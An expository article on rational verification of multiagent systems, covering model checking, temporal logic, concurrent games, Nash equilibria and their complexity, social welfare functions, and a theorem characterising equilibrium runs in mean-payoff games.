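# Social welfare in the verification of multiagent systems

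## Multiagent systems as games, and what it means to verify them

A multiagent system is a collection of programs, called agents, that act in a shared environment on behalf of different owners. Examples include trading programs on a stock exchange and self-driving cars at a junction. Formal verification uses proof or exhaustive search to check whether a system behaves as its designer intends. Rational verification adds game theory, treating the agents as players in a game and determining what can happen when each acts sensibly in pursuit of its own aim. An outcome can still be poor for all the agents even if none of them has a reason to change course. Research on social welfare in verification therefore also measures how well the agents fare as a group.

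### Model checking

The most successful method of formal verification is model checking, which dates from 1981. The user describes the system as a finite graph. The nodes are the system's possible states, the edges are the steps it can take, and each state is labelled with the basic facts that hold there, such as "a request is waiting". Servers and controllers are designed to run indefinitely, so their behaviours are infinite paths through the graph. The user writes the desired property as a logical formula, and a program called a model checker determines whether every path from the initial state satisfies it. If not, most checkers give a counterexample, which is a path on which the property fails. In *Rational Verification in Multi-Agent Systems*, Najib (2019) motivates the field with the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, which exploded 36 seconds after take-off in June 1996 because of an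 error in converting one data type to another. The mistake cost more than $500 million.

The usual language for the properties is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed for this purpose in 1977. It adds a few operators to propositional logic. X p means that p holds at the next step, F p means that p holds now or at some later step, and G p means that p holds now and at every later step. The formula p U q ("p until q") means that q holds at some step and p holds at every step before that. For example, G ¬crash means that the system never crashes, and G(request → F delivered) means that a delivery eventually follows every request. The operators can also be nested, so GF p means that p holds at infinitely many steps of a path, and FG p means that p holds at every step from some point on.

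Many practical requirements need only a small part of this language. General Reactivity of rank 1, or GR(1), consists of the LTL formulas of the form

(GF ψ₁ ∧ … ∧ GF ψₘ) → (GF φ₁ ∧ … ∧ GF φₙ),

where the ψ's and φ's describe single states and contain no temporal operators. A GR(1) formula for a server might require that if the network recovers again and again, then every client gets an answer again and again. The restriction looks modest, but it lowers the cost of verification a great deal.

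The standard algorithm for full LTL looks for a counterexample, a path that violates the property. It translates the negation of the property into an automaton, a machine that reads an infinite path and accepts it if the machine passes through certain marked states infinitely often. The algorithm then runs this automaton in step with the graph and searches for a path that the automaton accepts. Any such path is a counterexample, and if there is none, the property holds. The running time grows linearly with the size of the graph but exponentially with the length of the formula, so the method is workable as long as specifications are short.

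### Components with aims of their own

A model checker can analyse a multiagent system by treating the agents' choices as open and examining every path that some combination of choices could produce. Wooldridge, Gutierrez and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Verification*, accept this analysis as legitimate but argue that it leaves out much of what matters, because agents choose strategically and some of the possible paths will never occur. Their example is eBay, where every auction has a deadline and bidders respond by holding back until the last moment, a habit known as sniping. The rules do not prescribe sniping, and a designer who ignores what bidders want will not foresee it. Wooldridge and colleagues also object to a single standard of correctness, because each agent carries its owner's specification and these specifications may conflict.

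Computer scientists have long brought strategy into verification by assuming that the environment is hostile. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (Brice, 2024–2025) describes how the designer models the situation as a contest between the system and its environment, then looks for a strategy that guarantees the specification whatever the environment does. This abstraction is sensible when the environment is unpredictable, but it fits less well when the environment consists of other agents with their own aims. In Najib's example of autonomous cars, each car has its own destination, and none gets there sooner by keeping the others from theirs. A designer who assumes hostility guards against behaviour that nobody has a motive for, and may reject designs that would work well among self-interested agents.

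### Concurrent games

The concurrent game replaces the plain graph as the model. *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2022) builds it from a finite set of agents, a finite set of actions, a finite set of states with one initial state, and a transition function. At every step, all agents choose an action at the same time, and the transition function maps the current state and the joint action to the next state. States are labelled as in model checking, so LTL formulas apply to the resulting paths.

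An agent's strategy is a rule for choosing actions based on everything that has happened so far. In principle, this is a function on all finite histories, and an algorithm cannot take such a function as input because there are infinitely many histories. The usual solution is to represent a strategy as a finite-state machine with four parts: a finite set of internal states, an initial internal state, a rule that updates the internal state after each joint action, and a rule that assigns an action to each internal state. The internal states are the agent's memory, which has no upper limit on its size but is always finite, as in any real program.

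These machines are deterministic, so once every agent has picked one, the game produces exactly one run, an infinite sequence of states and joint actions. The game and the machines together have only finitely many configurations, so one must eventually recur, and from then on the run repeats. Every such run is therefore ultimately periodic, meaning that it consists of a finite start followed by one finite cycle repeated forever.

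The model also assumes that agents do not randomise and that each agent observes the whole history of play. The second assumption is strong, but without it agents have imperfect information, and rational verification becomes undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can answer every instance.

What remains is to specify what the agents want, and there are two common ways. The first gives each agent a goal in the form of an LTL or GR(1) formula. Its payoff is 1 if the run satisfies the formula and 0 if not, so the agent either meets its goal or misses it, with no degrees in between. The second assigns to each agent i an integer weight wᵢ(s) in every state s and takes the long-run average. For a run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the mean payoff is

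mp = lim inf (n → ∞) of (1/n) · (wᵢ(s₀) + wᵢ(s₁) + … + wᵢ(sₙ₋₁)).

Mean payoff is defined with the lower limit (lim inf) because the running averages of an arbitrary infinite sequence may not converge. On an ultimately periodic run they do converge, and the mean payoff is the average over the repeating cycle. For example, an agent that receives 7, 7 and then 1, 3, 1, 3 forever has a mean payoff of 2, because the two initial sevens don't affect the limit.

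A choice of strategies σ = (σ₁, …, σₙ) is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can gain by deviating alone. In symbols, for every agent i and every other strategy σᵢ′ open to it,

payᵢ(σ) ≥ payᵢ(σ₋ᵢ, σᵢ′),

where σ₋ᵢ stands for the strategies of everyone except i. With met-or-missed goals the condition becomes simpler, because an agent that meets its goal has nothing to gain. Only the agents that miss their goals matter, and for each of them it must be the case that no change of its own strategy would help.

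Wooldridge and colleagues illustrate the definition with a small file-sharing network. Two agents each upload or download at every step, and a download succeeds only if the other agent is uploading at that step. Each agent's goal is to download successfully infinitely often. If both upload at the first step, download at the second, and keep alternating, they always do the same thing at the same time, so no download succeeds. This is not an equilibrium, since either agent could shift its routine by one step and meet its goal. If both download at every step, neither meets its goal, but this is an equilibrium because neither can succeed by changing its own behavior while the other never uploads. Taking turns is also an equilibrium, and it satisfies both agents. The game has infinitely many equilibria, and in every one of them either both agents meet their goals or neither does.

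### Questions about equilibria

Like model checking, rational verification checks runs of a system against a specification, but it considers only the runs that equilibria produce. Its central problem, E-Nash, is to decide whether some Nash equilibrium of a given game produces a run that satisfies a given specification φ. The specification need not be any agent's goal, and may be a property that the designer hopes for or fears.

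The dual problem, A-Nash, is to decide whether every Nash equilibrium produces a run that satisfies φ. Either problem can be turned into the other, since φ holds in every equilibrium exactly when no equilibrium satisfies ¬φ. Najib (2024) describes the two problems as "Nash reachability" and "Nash invariance" in his summer school lecture slides, *Game-Theoretic Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*. The names come from the classical questions of whether a system can reach a condition and whether it always maintains one.

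A positive answer to A-Nash can be trivial, because the answer is always positive when a game has no Nash equilibrium. For example, suppose one agent sets a variable p and another sets a variable q, once and at the same time. The first wants the two values to match, and the second wants them to differ. This game has no equilibrium, because whatever they choose, one of them would rather have chosen otherwise. The third standard problem, non-emptiness, is to decide whether a game has any Nash equilibrium. It is the special case of E-Nash in which φ is always true. Gao, Gutierrez and Wooldridge, in *Iterated Boolean Games for Rational Verification*, treat a positive answer to non-emptiness as a minimal test of a well-behaved system, because they consider a game without equilibria inherently unstable.

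### How hard the questions are

Computer scientists classify problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the input size n. The class P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning within a bound such as n² or n³. Deciding whether one state of a graph can reach another is in P. NP contains the problems for which every yes answer has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, even if finding the proof is hard. A standard example is deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes a propositional formula true, where the assignment is the proof. The class coNP contains the problems for which every no answer has such a proof.

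In a one-shot Boolean game, each agent sets its own true-or-false variables once and has a propositional formula as its goal. Equilibrium questions about these games fall at different levels of the scale above. Checking whether a given set of choices is an equilibrium is a coNP problem, because a "no" can be proved by naming an agent and a better choice for it. Deciding whether any equilibrium exists is harder. A proposed equilibrium is short, but checking it means ruling out every deviation, which is itself a coNP task. Problems of this form, "is there an X such that for all Y a simple condition holds?", make up the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, written Σ₂ᵖ.

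PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it takes exponential time. 2EXPTIME allows doubly exponential time, where the bound is 2 to the power 2ᵖ⁽ⁿ⁾ for some polynomial p in the input size n. Even when p(n) is just n, this is about 4.3 billion for n = 5 and about 10⁷⁷ for n = 8.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class translates into it in polynomial time. Complete problems are the hardest in their class. For example, LTL model checking is PSPACE-complete, and both of the questions about one-shot Boolean games are complete for the classes named above. Each class from P through NP and Σ₂ᵖ to PSPACE contains the one before it, but whether any of them differ is an open question. 2EXPTIME is known to be larger than all of them, so a 2EXPTIME-complete problem provably has no algorithm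 that runs in polynomial time, or even in polynomial memory.

With LTL goals, E-Nash, A-Nash and non-emptiness are all 2EXPTIME-complete. *Iterated Boolean Games* (Gutierrez, Harrenstein and Wooldridge, 2014) introduced a repeated version of the Boolean games above, with LTL goals and finite-state strategies, and proved that deciding whether an equilibrium exists has this complexity. Checking whether given strategies form an equilibrium is PSPACE-complete, no harder than model checking, so the extra complexity comes from searching for strategies.

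The reason is that E-Nash contains an older problem, LTL synthesis, as a special case. LTL synthesis is the problem of deciding whether one agent can force an LTL formula γ to come true whatever its opponent does. Pnueli and Roni Rosner showed in 1989 that it is 2EXPTIME-complete. It becomes an E-Nash problem when one agent has the goal γ, the other has the goal ¬γ, and the specification is γ. If some equilibrium satisfies γ, the second agent misses its goal and cannot achieve it by changing strategy, so the first agent's strategy secures γ whatever the second agent does. Conversely, if the first agent has a strategy that always secures γ, that strategy forms an equilibrium with any strategy of the second agent. The complexity class is the same whether the input lists every state of the graph or describes the graph compactly, as a program would.

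Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues set out to find cases that are less forbidding, and their results depend heavily on what the agents want.

| Agents' goals | Specification | E-Nash | A-Nash | Non-emptiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL | LTL | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| GR(1) | LTL | PSPACE-complete | in PSPACE | polynomial for a fixed number of agents |
| GR(1) | GR(1) | polynomial for a fixed number of agents | polynomial for a fixed number of agents | polynomial for a fixed number of agents |
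| Mean payoff | LTL | PSPACE-complete | in PSPACE | NP-complete |
| Mean payoff | GR(1) | NP-complete | in coNP | NP-complete |

"Polynomial for a fixed number of agents" means the running time is exponential in the number of agents but polynomial in everything else, so the method is practical for large graphs with few agents. Non-emptiness involves no specification, so its entries depend only on the goals. The problems with an LTL specification are PSPACE-hard because they include model checking as a special case. If every agent has a goal that is always true, every run is an equilibrium run. The problems in the lower four rows avoid the synthesis problem that LTL goals involve. The mean-payoff rows matter most for collective welfare, since long-run averages can be added up and compared.

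### An example with two agents

The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is the simplest game in which the quality of an equilibrium matters. Two agents each cooperate (C) or defect (D) at every step, forever. The state records the last joint action, so there are four states, CC, CD, DC and DD, with the first agent's action written first. The weights are as follows, again with the first agent's first.

| | Second agent plays C | Second agent plays D |
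|---|---|---|
| **First agent plays C** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First agent plays D** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Play starts in CC, although the starting state does not affect long-run averages. A run that alternates between CD and DC gives each agent 0 and 5 in turn, for a mean payoff of 2.5.

If the agents played only once, each would do better by defecting whatever the other did, since 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. The only equilibrium would be DD, which is worse for both than CC. Repetition changes this because agents who will meet again can make cooperation conditional.

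Two machines are enough to show the effect. The unconditional machine has one internal state and always defects. The conditional machine has two internal states and cooperates until the other agent defects, then defects forever. If both agents use the conditional machine, the run stays in CC and the mean payoffs are (3,3). If both use the unconditional machine, the run stays in DD after the start and the mean payoffs are (1,1). Both pairs are Nash equilibria, because an agent gains nothing by deviating alone when the other either responds to defection by defecting forever or always defects anyway. If the first agent uses the conditional machine and the second uses the unconditional one, the pair is not an equilibrium. The run passes through CD once and then stays in DD, so the second agent's single payoff of 5 does not affect its mean payoff, which is 1 when it could have been 3 by cooperating.

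Suppose a designer wants to know whether the agents can settle into behaviour in which neither ever takes advantage of the other. With state names as labels, the LTL specification is G(CC ∨ DD). The answer to this E-Nash question is yes, because the cooperative equilibrium and the equilibrium of permanent defection both satisfy the specification. Each agent's average payoff under permanent defection is only a third of its average under cooperation, but an algorithm that returns a pair of strategies with its answer may return either pair, since both are correct solutions to the problem as posed.

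In a game this small, the designer could ask for an equilibrium that satisfies G CC, but only because the table makes it easy to see which state to ask for. LTL formulas describe which states a run visits and in what order, and no LTL formula can express in general that a long-run average is at least 2. In a larger game, a good outcome may be a long cycle through states that favour different agents in turn, and the designer would have to know the best cycle before asking for it. The alternative is to compare runs using a welfare function, which computes a number for each run from all the agents' payoffs.

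## From individual payoffs to a measure of collective welfare

A welfare function sw: ℝⁿ → ℝ maps the payoffs of a game's n agents to a single number. The welfare of a run π is sw(pay₁(π), …, payₙ(π)), and a higher number means that the agents do better as a group by the function's standard. Gutierrez and colleagues bring the two best known of the many welfare functions from economics into rational verification. They use them only with mean payoffs because welfare is a matter of degree, and when goals are either met or missed, the sum of the payoffs is just the number of satisfied agents.

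### Four ways to rank payoff lists

Utilitarian welfare is the sum of the payoffs, and egalitarian welfare is the smallest of them:

usw(π) = pay₁(π) + … + payₙ(π)

esw(π) = min {pay₁(π), …, payₙ(π)}

The sum of the agents' payoffs does not depend on how those payoffs are distributed. As Endriss (2010) points out in *Lecture Notes on Fair Division*, payoffs of 101 and 0 have a higher sum than payoffs of 50 and 50. The minimum has a different limitation, since it depends only on the worst-off agent's payoff.

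The Nash product multiplies the payoffs together. It takes its name from John Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining, and it makes sense only for positive payoffs, because two negative payoffs would have a positive product. It rises with the total and with equality. For example, payoffs of 4 and 4 give 16, while payoffs of 2 and 6, with the same total, give 12. Leximin refines the minimum. It compares two lists of payoffs by their lowest payoffs, then by their second-lowest if the lowest are equal, and so on.

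The four measures can disagree about the same outcomes, as these payoffs for three agents show.

| Payoffs | Sum | Minimum | Nash product | Place under leximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 1, 9, 12 | 22 | 1 | 108 | fourth |
| B: 3, 6, 8 | 17 | 3 | 144 | third |
| C: 4, 4, 7 | 15 | 4 | 112 | second |
| D: 4, 5, 5 | 14 | 4 | 100 | first |

A has the highest sum and B the highest product. C and D tie on the minimum, but leximin ranks D higher because the second-worst-off agent gets 5 in D and 4 in C. The leximin order here is the reverse of the order by sum.

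Strictly speaking, leximin is an ordering rather than a welfare function, because no function from lists of real numbers to single numbers reproduces it for all such lists. A program can approximate it by sorting the payoffs from worst to best, multiplying them by 1, α, α² and so on for some small α, and adding the results. With α = 0.1, D scores 4.55 and C scores 4.47.

The choice of these measures is less arbitrary than it may look. Moulin (2002), in *Cardinal Welfarism*, starts from a few conditions on how to rank lists of positive payoffs. An agent who gets the same payoff in two outcomes should not affect the comparison between them. Multiplying everyone's payoff by the same positive number should change no ranking. Moving some payoff from a better-off agent to a worse-off one, so that the total stays the same and the gap narrows, should never lower welfare. Together with continuity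 and equal treatment of the agents, these conditions leave a single family of functions:

- the sum of uᵢᵖ, for a fixed p above 0 and at most 1
- the sum of log uᵢ
- minus the sum of 1/uᵢ^q, for a fixed q above 0

Setting p = 1 gives the utilitarian sum. The sum of logarithms ranks outcomes as the Nash product does, and leximin is the limit as q goes to infinity. Moving along the family from the utilitarian sum to leximin therefore gives increasing priority to the worse-off.

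The plain minimum fails the condition about unaffected agents. In an example from Endriss, the payoff lists (1, 7, 8) and (1, 3, 5) tie because both have a minimum of 1. If the first agent gets 11 in both lists instead, the minima become 7 and 3, so the first list ranks higher. The comparison therefore depends on the payoff of an agent who gets the same amount under either list.

### Welfare and the equilibrium condition

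The equilibrium condition compares an agent's payoff only with what that agent could get by deviating alone. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, permanent defection satisfies this condition and gives each agent a payoff of 1. Mutual cooperation would give each agent 3, but the condition doesn't consider that payoff because both agents would have to change strategy to reach it. A welfare function compares whole lists of payoffs, such as (1, 1) and (3, 3). It must also rank lists such as (5, 0) and (3, 3), which requires weighing one agent's gain against the other's loss.

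Equilibrium is also a property of strategies, including what they would do in situations that never arise. A run that stays in CC forever can come from two machines that cooperate conditionally, which are in equilibrium, or from two that always cooperate, which are not, because either agent could raise its mean payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting. Both pairs produce the same run and therefore the same welfare, 6 by the sum and 3 by the minimum, although only the conditional machines would punish a defection.

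Welfare depends only on the run, so a designer can look for the highest welfare of any run without considering whether the agents would choose it. This is the planner's optimum, the best result for someone who could dictate every agent's actions. For utilitarian welfare, the planner adds up the agents' weights in each state and finds the reachable cycle with the highest average total. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the totals are 6 in CC, 5 in CD and DC, and 2 in DD, so the optimum is 6, achieved by staying in CC. The egalitarian optimum is 3, also achieved by staying in CC, because the total is at most 6 and the worse-off of the two agents can get at most half of it.

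Welfare depends only on a run's payoffs, an assumption that economists call welfarism. *Designing Equilibria in Concurrent Games with Social Welfare and Temporal Logic Constraints* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2024) describes two delivery robots that shuttle between opposite corners of a grid three squares wide and two squares deep. Each move uses 1 unit of energy and each arrival earns 3, so a robot on a shortest route receives −1 and 2 in turn, a mean payoff of ½. In one equilibrium the robots use different middle squares. In another they repeatedly enter the same middle square at the same time and risk a collision. Both robots get ½ in either equilibrium, so every welfare function gives the two runs the same value. A designer who wants to prevent collisions has to forbid them in the specification or lower the weights of the states where they can happen.

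### Changing one agent's units

The third difference from equilibrium is that the planner's optimum depends on the scale of each agent's payoffs. Suppose the second agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma now counts in smaller units, so that all its weights are ten times as large. The planner's optimum changes, but the equilibria stay the same. The second agent's equilibrium condition is unaffected because pay₂(σ) ≥ pay₂(σ′) holds exactly when 10 · pay₂(σ) ≥ 10 · pay₂(σ′), and the first agent's condition does not involve the second agent's payoff.

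| State held forever | Original payoffs | Sum | Rescaled payoffs | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 3, 3 | 6 | 3, 30 | 33 |
| CD | 0, 5 | 5 | 0, 50 | 50 |
| DC | 5, 0 | 5 | 5, 0 | 5 |
| DD | 1, 1 | 2 | 1, 10 | 11 |

In the long run, an ultimately periodic run spends a fixed fraction of its time in each state. Its sum is the average of the four states' totals, weighted by those fractions, so it cannot exceed the largest total. With the original weights, the best run by the sum stays in CC, with 6. When the second agent's weights are multiplied by 10, the best run stays in CD, with 50, although the first agent cooperates forever and gets 0 while the second defects forever. If the factor is k instead of 10, CC totals 3 + 3k and CD totals 5k, so any k above 1.5 is enough to put CD ahead. If k is below ⅔, DC has the largest total, 5.

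The rescaling benefits the second agent if the planner maximises the sum, but hurts it if the planner maximises the minimum. After the rescaling, the first agent is the worse-off one in CC, and the planner can raise its payoff by letting it exploit the second agent most of the time. The best run repeats a cycle of 32 steps, 5 in CC and 27 in DC, which gives each agent about 4.69. In its old units, the second agent gets about 0.47, down from 3.

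If the second agent's weights all grow by a factor of 10, the Nash product of every run also grows tenfold, so CC remains the best run, with a product of 90 instead of 9. Now suppose those weights each rise by 10 instead. The equilibria again stay the same, and every sum rises by 10, so CC still has the highest sum. But the Nash product is now 3 × 13 = 39 for CC and 5 × 10 = 50 for DC, so playing DC forever has the highest product.

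According to Moulin, the utilitarian ranking depends on the units of each agent's scale but not on where its zero is, while the Nash ranking depends on the zeros but not the units. Every other welfare ordering depends on both.

### Comparing payoffs across agents

A modeller who uses the sum or the minimum must therefore justify a common scale of payoffs. Sometimes this is easy. Moulin notes that the distance from someone's home to a public facility is objective, and so, largely, is the amount of a vitamin that a person needs, but no common scale measures people's taste for cake or art. The two robots use the same kind of energy, so the amounts they use can be compared. Justifying a common scale is harder when each owner supplies the weights for its own agent. One owner may write 10 where another writes 1 out of habit, or to make its agent's payoffs count for more.

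Economists have argued about such comparisons since at least the 1930s, when Lionel Robbins maintained that no observation can show that one person is more satisfied than another. In his view, the comparison requires a value judgement that economic science cannot supply. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951 shows that, without such comparisons, no rule for combining individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking meets a short list of mild conditions. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Solomonic Judgment vs Sophists Economists and Calculators* interprets this result to mean that individual preference orderings alone are not enough to judge aggregate welfare.

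John Harsanyi defended adding individual utilities in 1955, with an argument that *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) summarises. He extended collective preferences to lotteries over outcomes and required them to obey the axioms of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had set out for individuals. If collective preferences also respect unanimous individual preferences and meet a further independence axiom, then collective welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem allows any weights, including the factor of 10 in the example, so it gives a reason to add payoffs without fixing how many units of one agent's payoff are worth one unit of another's.

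Amartya Sen proposed a middle position in 1970. He argued that we can be sure Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than the other Romans lost, even without an exact rate of exchange between his satisfaction and theirs. Sen therefore proposed using a range of rates and ranking one outcome above another when its sum is higher at every rate in the range. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, CC has the highest sum for every factor between ⅔ and 1.5, so a modeller who is confident that the true factor between the two players' scales lies in that range can call CC the utilitarian optimum without knowing its exact value.

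Later theorems by Sen, by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers, and by Kevin Roberts establish which welfare functions each kind of comparison supports. *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control* (Shilov, Elokda and colleagues, 2025) collects these results for engineers. It assumes that the group prefers one outcome to another whenever every agent does, and that the ranking of two outcomes depends only on the agents' costs in those two. The table restates the results for payoffs instead of costs.

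| Comparisons between agents that make sense | Changes that must not affect the ranking | Welfare function |
|---|---|---|
| Levels: who is worse off | The same increasing function for all agents | Minimum, given a mild equity condition |
| Gains and losses | A common factor, and a separate constant for each agent | Weighted sum |
| Levels, gains and losses | A common factor and a common constant | Average plus a term for inequality, for example a mix of average and minimum |
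| None | A separate factor and constant for each agent | None that gives every agent a say, unless the modeller fixes a benchmark outcome |

The weights in the second row become equal if the modeller also requires that the agents be treated equally. In the last row, a modeller who has a benchmark can use the product of the agents' gains over that benchmark, which is a form of the Nash product.

Shilov and colleagues warn against using the numbers for more than ranking outcomes without care. When only gains and losses are comparable, we can say that one change is three times as good as another, but the welfare of a single outcome has no meaning until someone fixes a unit and a zero. This affects the welfare threshold problem, which is to decide whether some equilibrium has welfare of at least a given number, because the answer depends on the units. In the original Prisoner's Dilemma, no run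 has a sum above 6, so the answer for a threshold of 10 is no. After the rescaling, the cooperative equilibrium totals 33 and the answer is yes, although the agents behave exactly as before.

### Normalisation, benchmarks and money

One way to put all agents on the same scale is to shift and stretch each agent's payoffs so that its worst possible outcome counts as 0 and its best as 1. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent's payoff in CC then becomes 0.6, whether or not the second agent has multiplied its weights by 10, and CC again has the highest sum.

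However, an agent's normalised payoffs depend on its best and worst outcomes, even if nobody ever chooses them. Suppose we add a fifth state to the original game, worth 0 to the first agent and 20 to the second. The second agent's normalised payoffs in the other states shrink to a quarter of their previous size, so CC now totals 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75 and falls below DC, which still totals 1. Normalisation also gives the same weight to an agent with a lot at stake as to one whose best and worst outcomes hardly differ.

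Scale-free measures do not require a choice of units. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adopts the Nash product partly for this reason, since a designer who maximises it need not tune the relative sizes of the different rewards. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) uses it to combine feedback from several parties, so that none can dominate just because its values are on a larger scale.

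The Nash product requires a benchmark from which to measure each agent's gains. Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura, who gave an axiomatic basis for the product in 1979, proposed using an outcome that is among the worst imaginable for everyone, such as the death of all members of society. A modeller can also use an outcome of the game. If an agent's payoffs u change to au + b, its gain over a benchmark payoff u₀ changes from u − u₀ to a(u − u₀), so the constant b drops out and the factor a does not affect the ranking of outcomes.

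An example from Moulin illustrates the method for outcomes that mix different states over time, as the runs of a game do. Ann and Bob share a shop that they can set up in three ways, with the following sales in thousands of dollars.

| | Setup a | Setup b | Setup c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 60 | 50 | 30 |
| Bob | 80 | 110 | 150 |

The minimum is highest in a and the sum is highest in c, but both results only reflect the larger size of Bob's business. Moulin measures each one's gain from their worst outcome, which is 30 for Ann and 80 for Bob. The product of these gains is highest if they use b seven-eighths of the time and c the rest, which gives Ann a gain of 17.5 and Bob 35. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution instead gives both the same fraction of their largest possible gain. It uses slightly more of c, and the gains are about 16.2 and 37.7. Neither mix would change if Bob reported his sales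 in cents.

Shilov and colleagues apply the product to irrigation, where a regulator cannot compare how much water is worth to farmers with different crops and soils. Farmer i gets a benefit qᵢxᵢ from an amount xᵢ of water, and the regulator maximises the product of (qᵢxᵢ)^cᵢ, where cᵢ stands for the farmer's water rights. The unknown qᵢ only multiply the product by a constant, so they do not affect the solution. Each farmer receives water in proportion to its rights, a rule that many irrigation authorities already use.

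Another reply is to express all payoffs in money. This gives the sum a concrete meaning if the agents can also pay one another. Endriss, Maudet and colleagues (2011) prove in *Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources* that, with such payments, a deal can make all its participants better off exactly when it raises the sum of utilities. If every participant gains more than it pays, the total gain must be positive, because the payments add up to zero. Conversely, if a deal raises the sum by G among n agents, each agent can pay its own gain minus G/n, or receive money if that figure is negative. The payments then add up to zero and every agent ends up G/n better off.

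In the rescaled Prisoner's Dilemma, moving from CC to CD lowers the first agent's payoff by 3 and raises the second agent's by 20. If both payoffs are in the same currency, the second agent can pay the first 11.5 per step, leaving each 8.5 better off than under CC. Without such payments, the first agent gets 0 under CD, even though the total is 50.

Money is an imperfect common scale because a dollar may mean much more to a poor person than to a rich one. Shilov and colleagues observe that traffic engineers who design tolls often convert travel time into money without accounting for incomes. They mention counting minutes instead, because everyone has 24 hours in a day. In their example, long-distance and short-distance commuters share a final stretch of road with a fast and a slow link. The total delay is the same whoever takes the fast link. If the planner adds a term for the longest individual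 delay, the long-distance commuters get some compensation for the time they lost earlier in the trip.

### Choosing a function for the application

In *Welfare Engineering in Multiagent Systems*, Endriss and Maudet propose that designers of software agents pick the welfare measure that suits the system's purpose, whereas philosophers usually debate utilitarian and egalitarian principles as general answers for human society. The paper's main example is an observation satellite paid for jointly by several owners. Each owner expects a fair share of its use, so the egalitarian measure fits. Traders on an electronic marketplace owe each other nothing, so Pareto optimality may be enough for the designer. Endriss and Maudet's short 2005 article, *Multiagent Resource Allocation and Welfare Engineering*, also recommends the sum as a measure of overall profit in electronic commerce, and the minimum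 for a service that must meet the basic needs of many customers.

Some welfare measures that would be hard to defend for people are sensible for programs. If a designer sends out several agents with the same goal and needs only one to succeed, the right measure may be the highest payoff any agent receives, which Endriss and Maudet call elitist welfare.

They also find a practical use for John Rawls's veil of ignorance, the thought experiment in which people choose the principles of their society without knowing what place they will have in it. Someone deciding whether to let their software agent negotiate in a system is in a similar position, and would want to know the system's principles first.

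Endriss and colleagues even call the choice of measure a technical design decision. This is convincing when one designer owns all the agents, as in the elitist case. It is less convincing when the agents act for different people, because the payoffs then represent those people's interests and we must again ask how to compare them. The satellite example itself depends on a judgement about what the owners owe one another.

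The second part of welfare engineering is to design agents whose own decisions lead to the chosen optimum. Endriss and Maudet illustrate this with Bob, who has a glass, and Mary, who has a bottle of wine. The glass is worth 3 to Bob and 5 to Mary, and the wine is worth 12 to Bob and 7 to Mary. If they swap, Bob's utility rises from 3 to 12 and Mary's falls from 7 to 5, which raises both the minimum and the sum. Agents that accept every deal that raises the lowest utility among its participants will make the swap, and a series of such deals always ends at the highest possible minimum. But a self-interested Mary with no prospect of payment would refuse, because she loses 2. Rational verification assumes self-interested agents like her, so a designer who adds welfare to it has to find out how much welfare the agents can reach when any of them may refuse.

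## How the Nash condition becomes a test on single runs

An algorithm that measures the welfare of equilibria first has to find them. It cannot try every strategy, because there are infinitely many, so it examines runs instead. A run comes from an equilibrium exactly when no agent could gain by leaving it, given that all the others would respond by punishing that agent. The algorithm can check this using only the run and a finite table of numbers that it computes in advance.

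Brice treats this test as folklore for games in which agents move one at a time. For concurrent games with mean payoffs, Ummels and Wojtczak proved in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Limit-Average Games* (2011) that deciding whether some equilibrium in deterministic strategies keeps every agent's payoff within given limits is NP-complete. Gutierrez and colleagues take the idea of a secure value from that work and turn the test into a theorem about single runs.

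### Punishment values and secure moves

Suppose agent i leaves an agreed run and the game arrives in state s. The other agents now set aside their own aims and try to keep i's payoff as low as they can. The punishment value punᵢ(s) is the mean payoff that i can still secure:

punᵢ(s) = min over σ₋ᵢ of max over σᵢ of payᵢ(σ₋ᵢ, σᵢ), for runs that start in s.

The others choose their strategies σ₋ᵢ first, and i then picks its best reply.

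To compute agent i's punishment value, Gutierrez and colleagues treat all the other agents as a single opponent whose gain is i's loss. The other agents need no memory to punish i, only a fixed table that lists what each of them does in each state. Deciding whether a punishment value reaches a given number is in both NP and coNP, and known algorithms are fast when the weights are small.

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that always defects gets at least 1 at every step after the start, whatever the other agent does. The other agent can hold it to 1 by always defecting as well. Both agents therefore have a punishment value of 1 in all four states.

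A move is a joint action taken in a particular state. For a number z, a move is z-secure for agent i if punᵢ(s′) ≤ z for every state s′ that i can reach while the others keep their actions, whether or not i changes its own. If i deviates from a z-secure move, the others can hold its payoff to z or less.

### The theorem and its proof

Gutierrez and colleagues prove that the following two conditions are equivalent for every ultimately periodic run π of a mean-payoff game:

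1. Some Nash equilibrium produces π.
2. Each agent i has a bound zᵢ, equal to one of its punishment values, such that every move of π is zᵢ-secure for i and payᵢ(π) ≥ zᵢ.

To show that the first condition implies the second, suppose an equilibrium produces π. For each agent i, let zᵢ be the highest punishment value among the states that i could reach by changing its action at some step of π. Every move of π is then zᵢ-secure. If payᵢ(π) were less than zᵢ, agent i could follow π until a state with punishment value zᵢ came within reach, and then go there. No matter how the other agents' machines continued, i would have a reply that gives it at least zᵢ. The finitely many steps before the deviation do not affect the long-run average, so i would gain by deviating, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.

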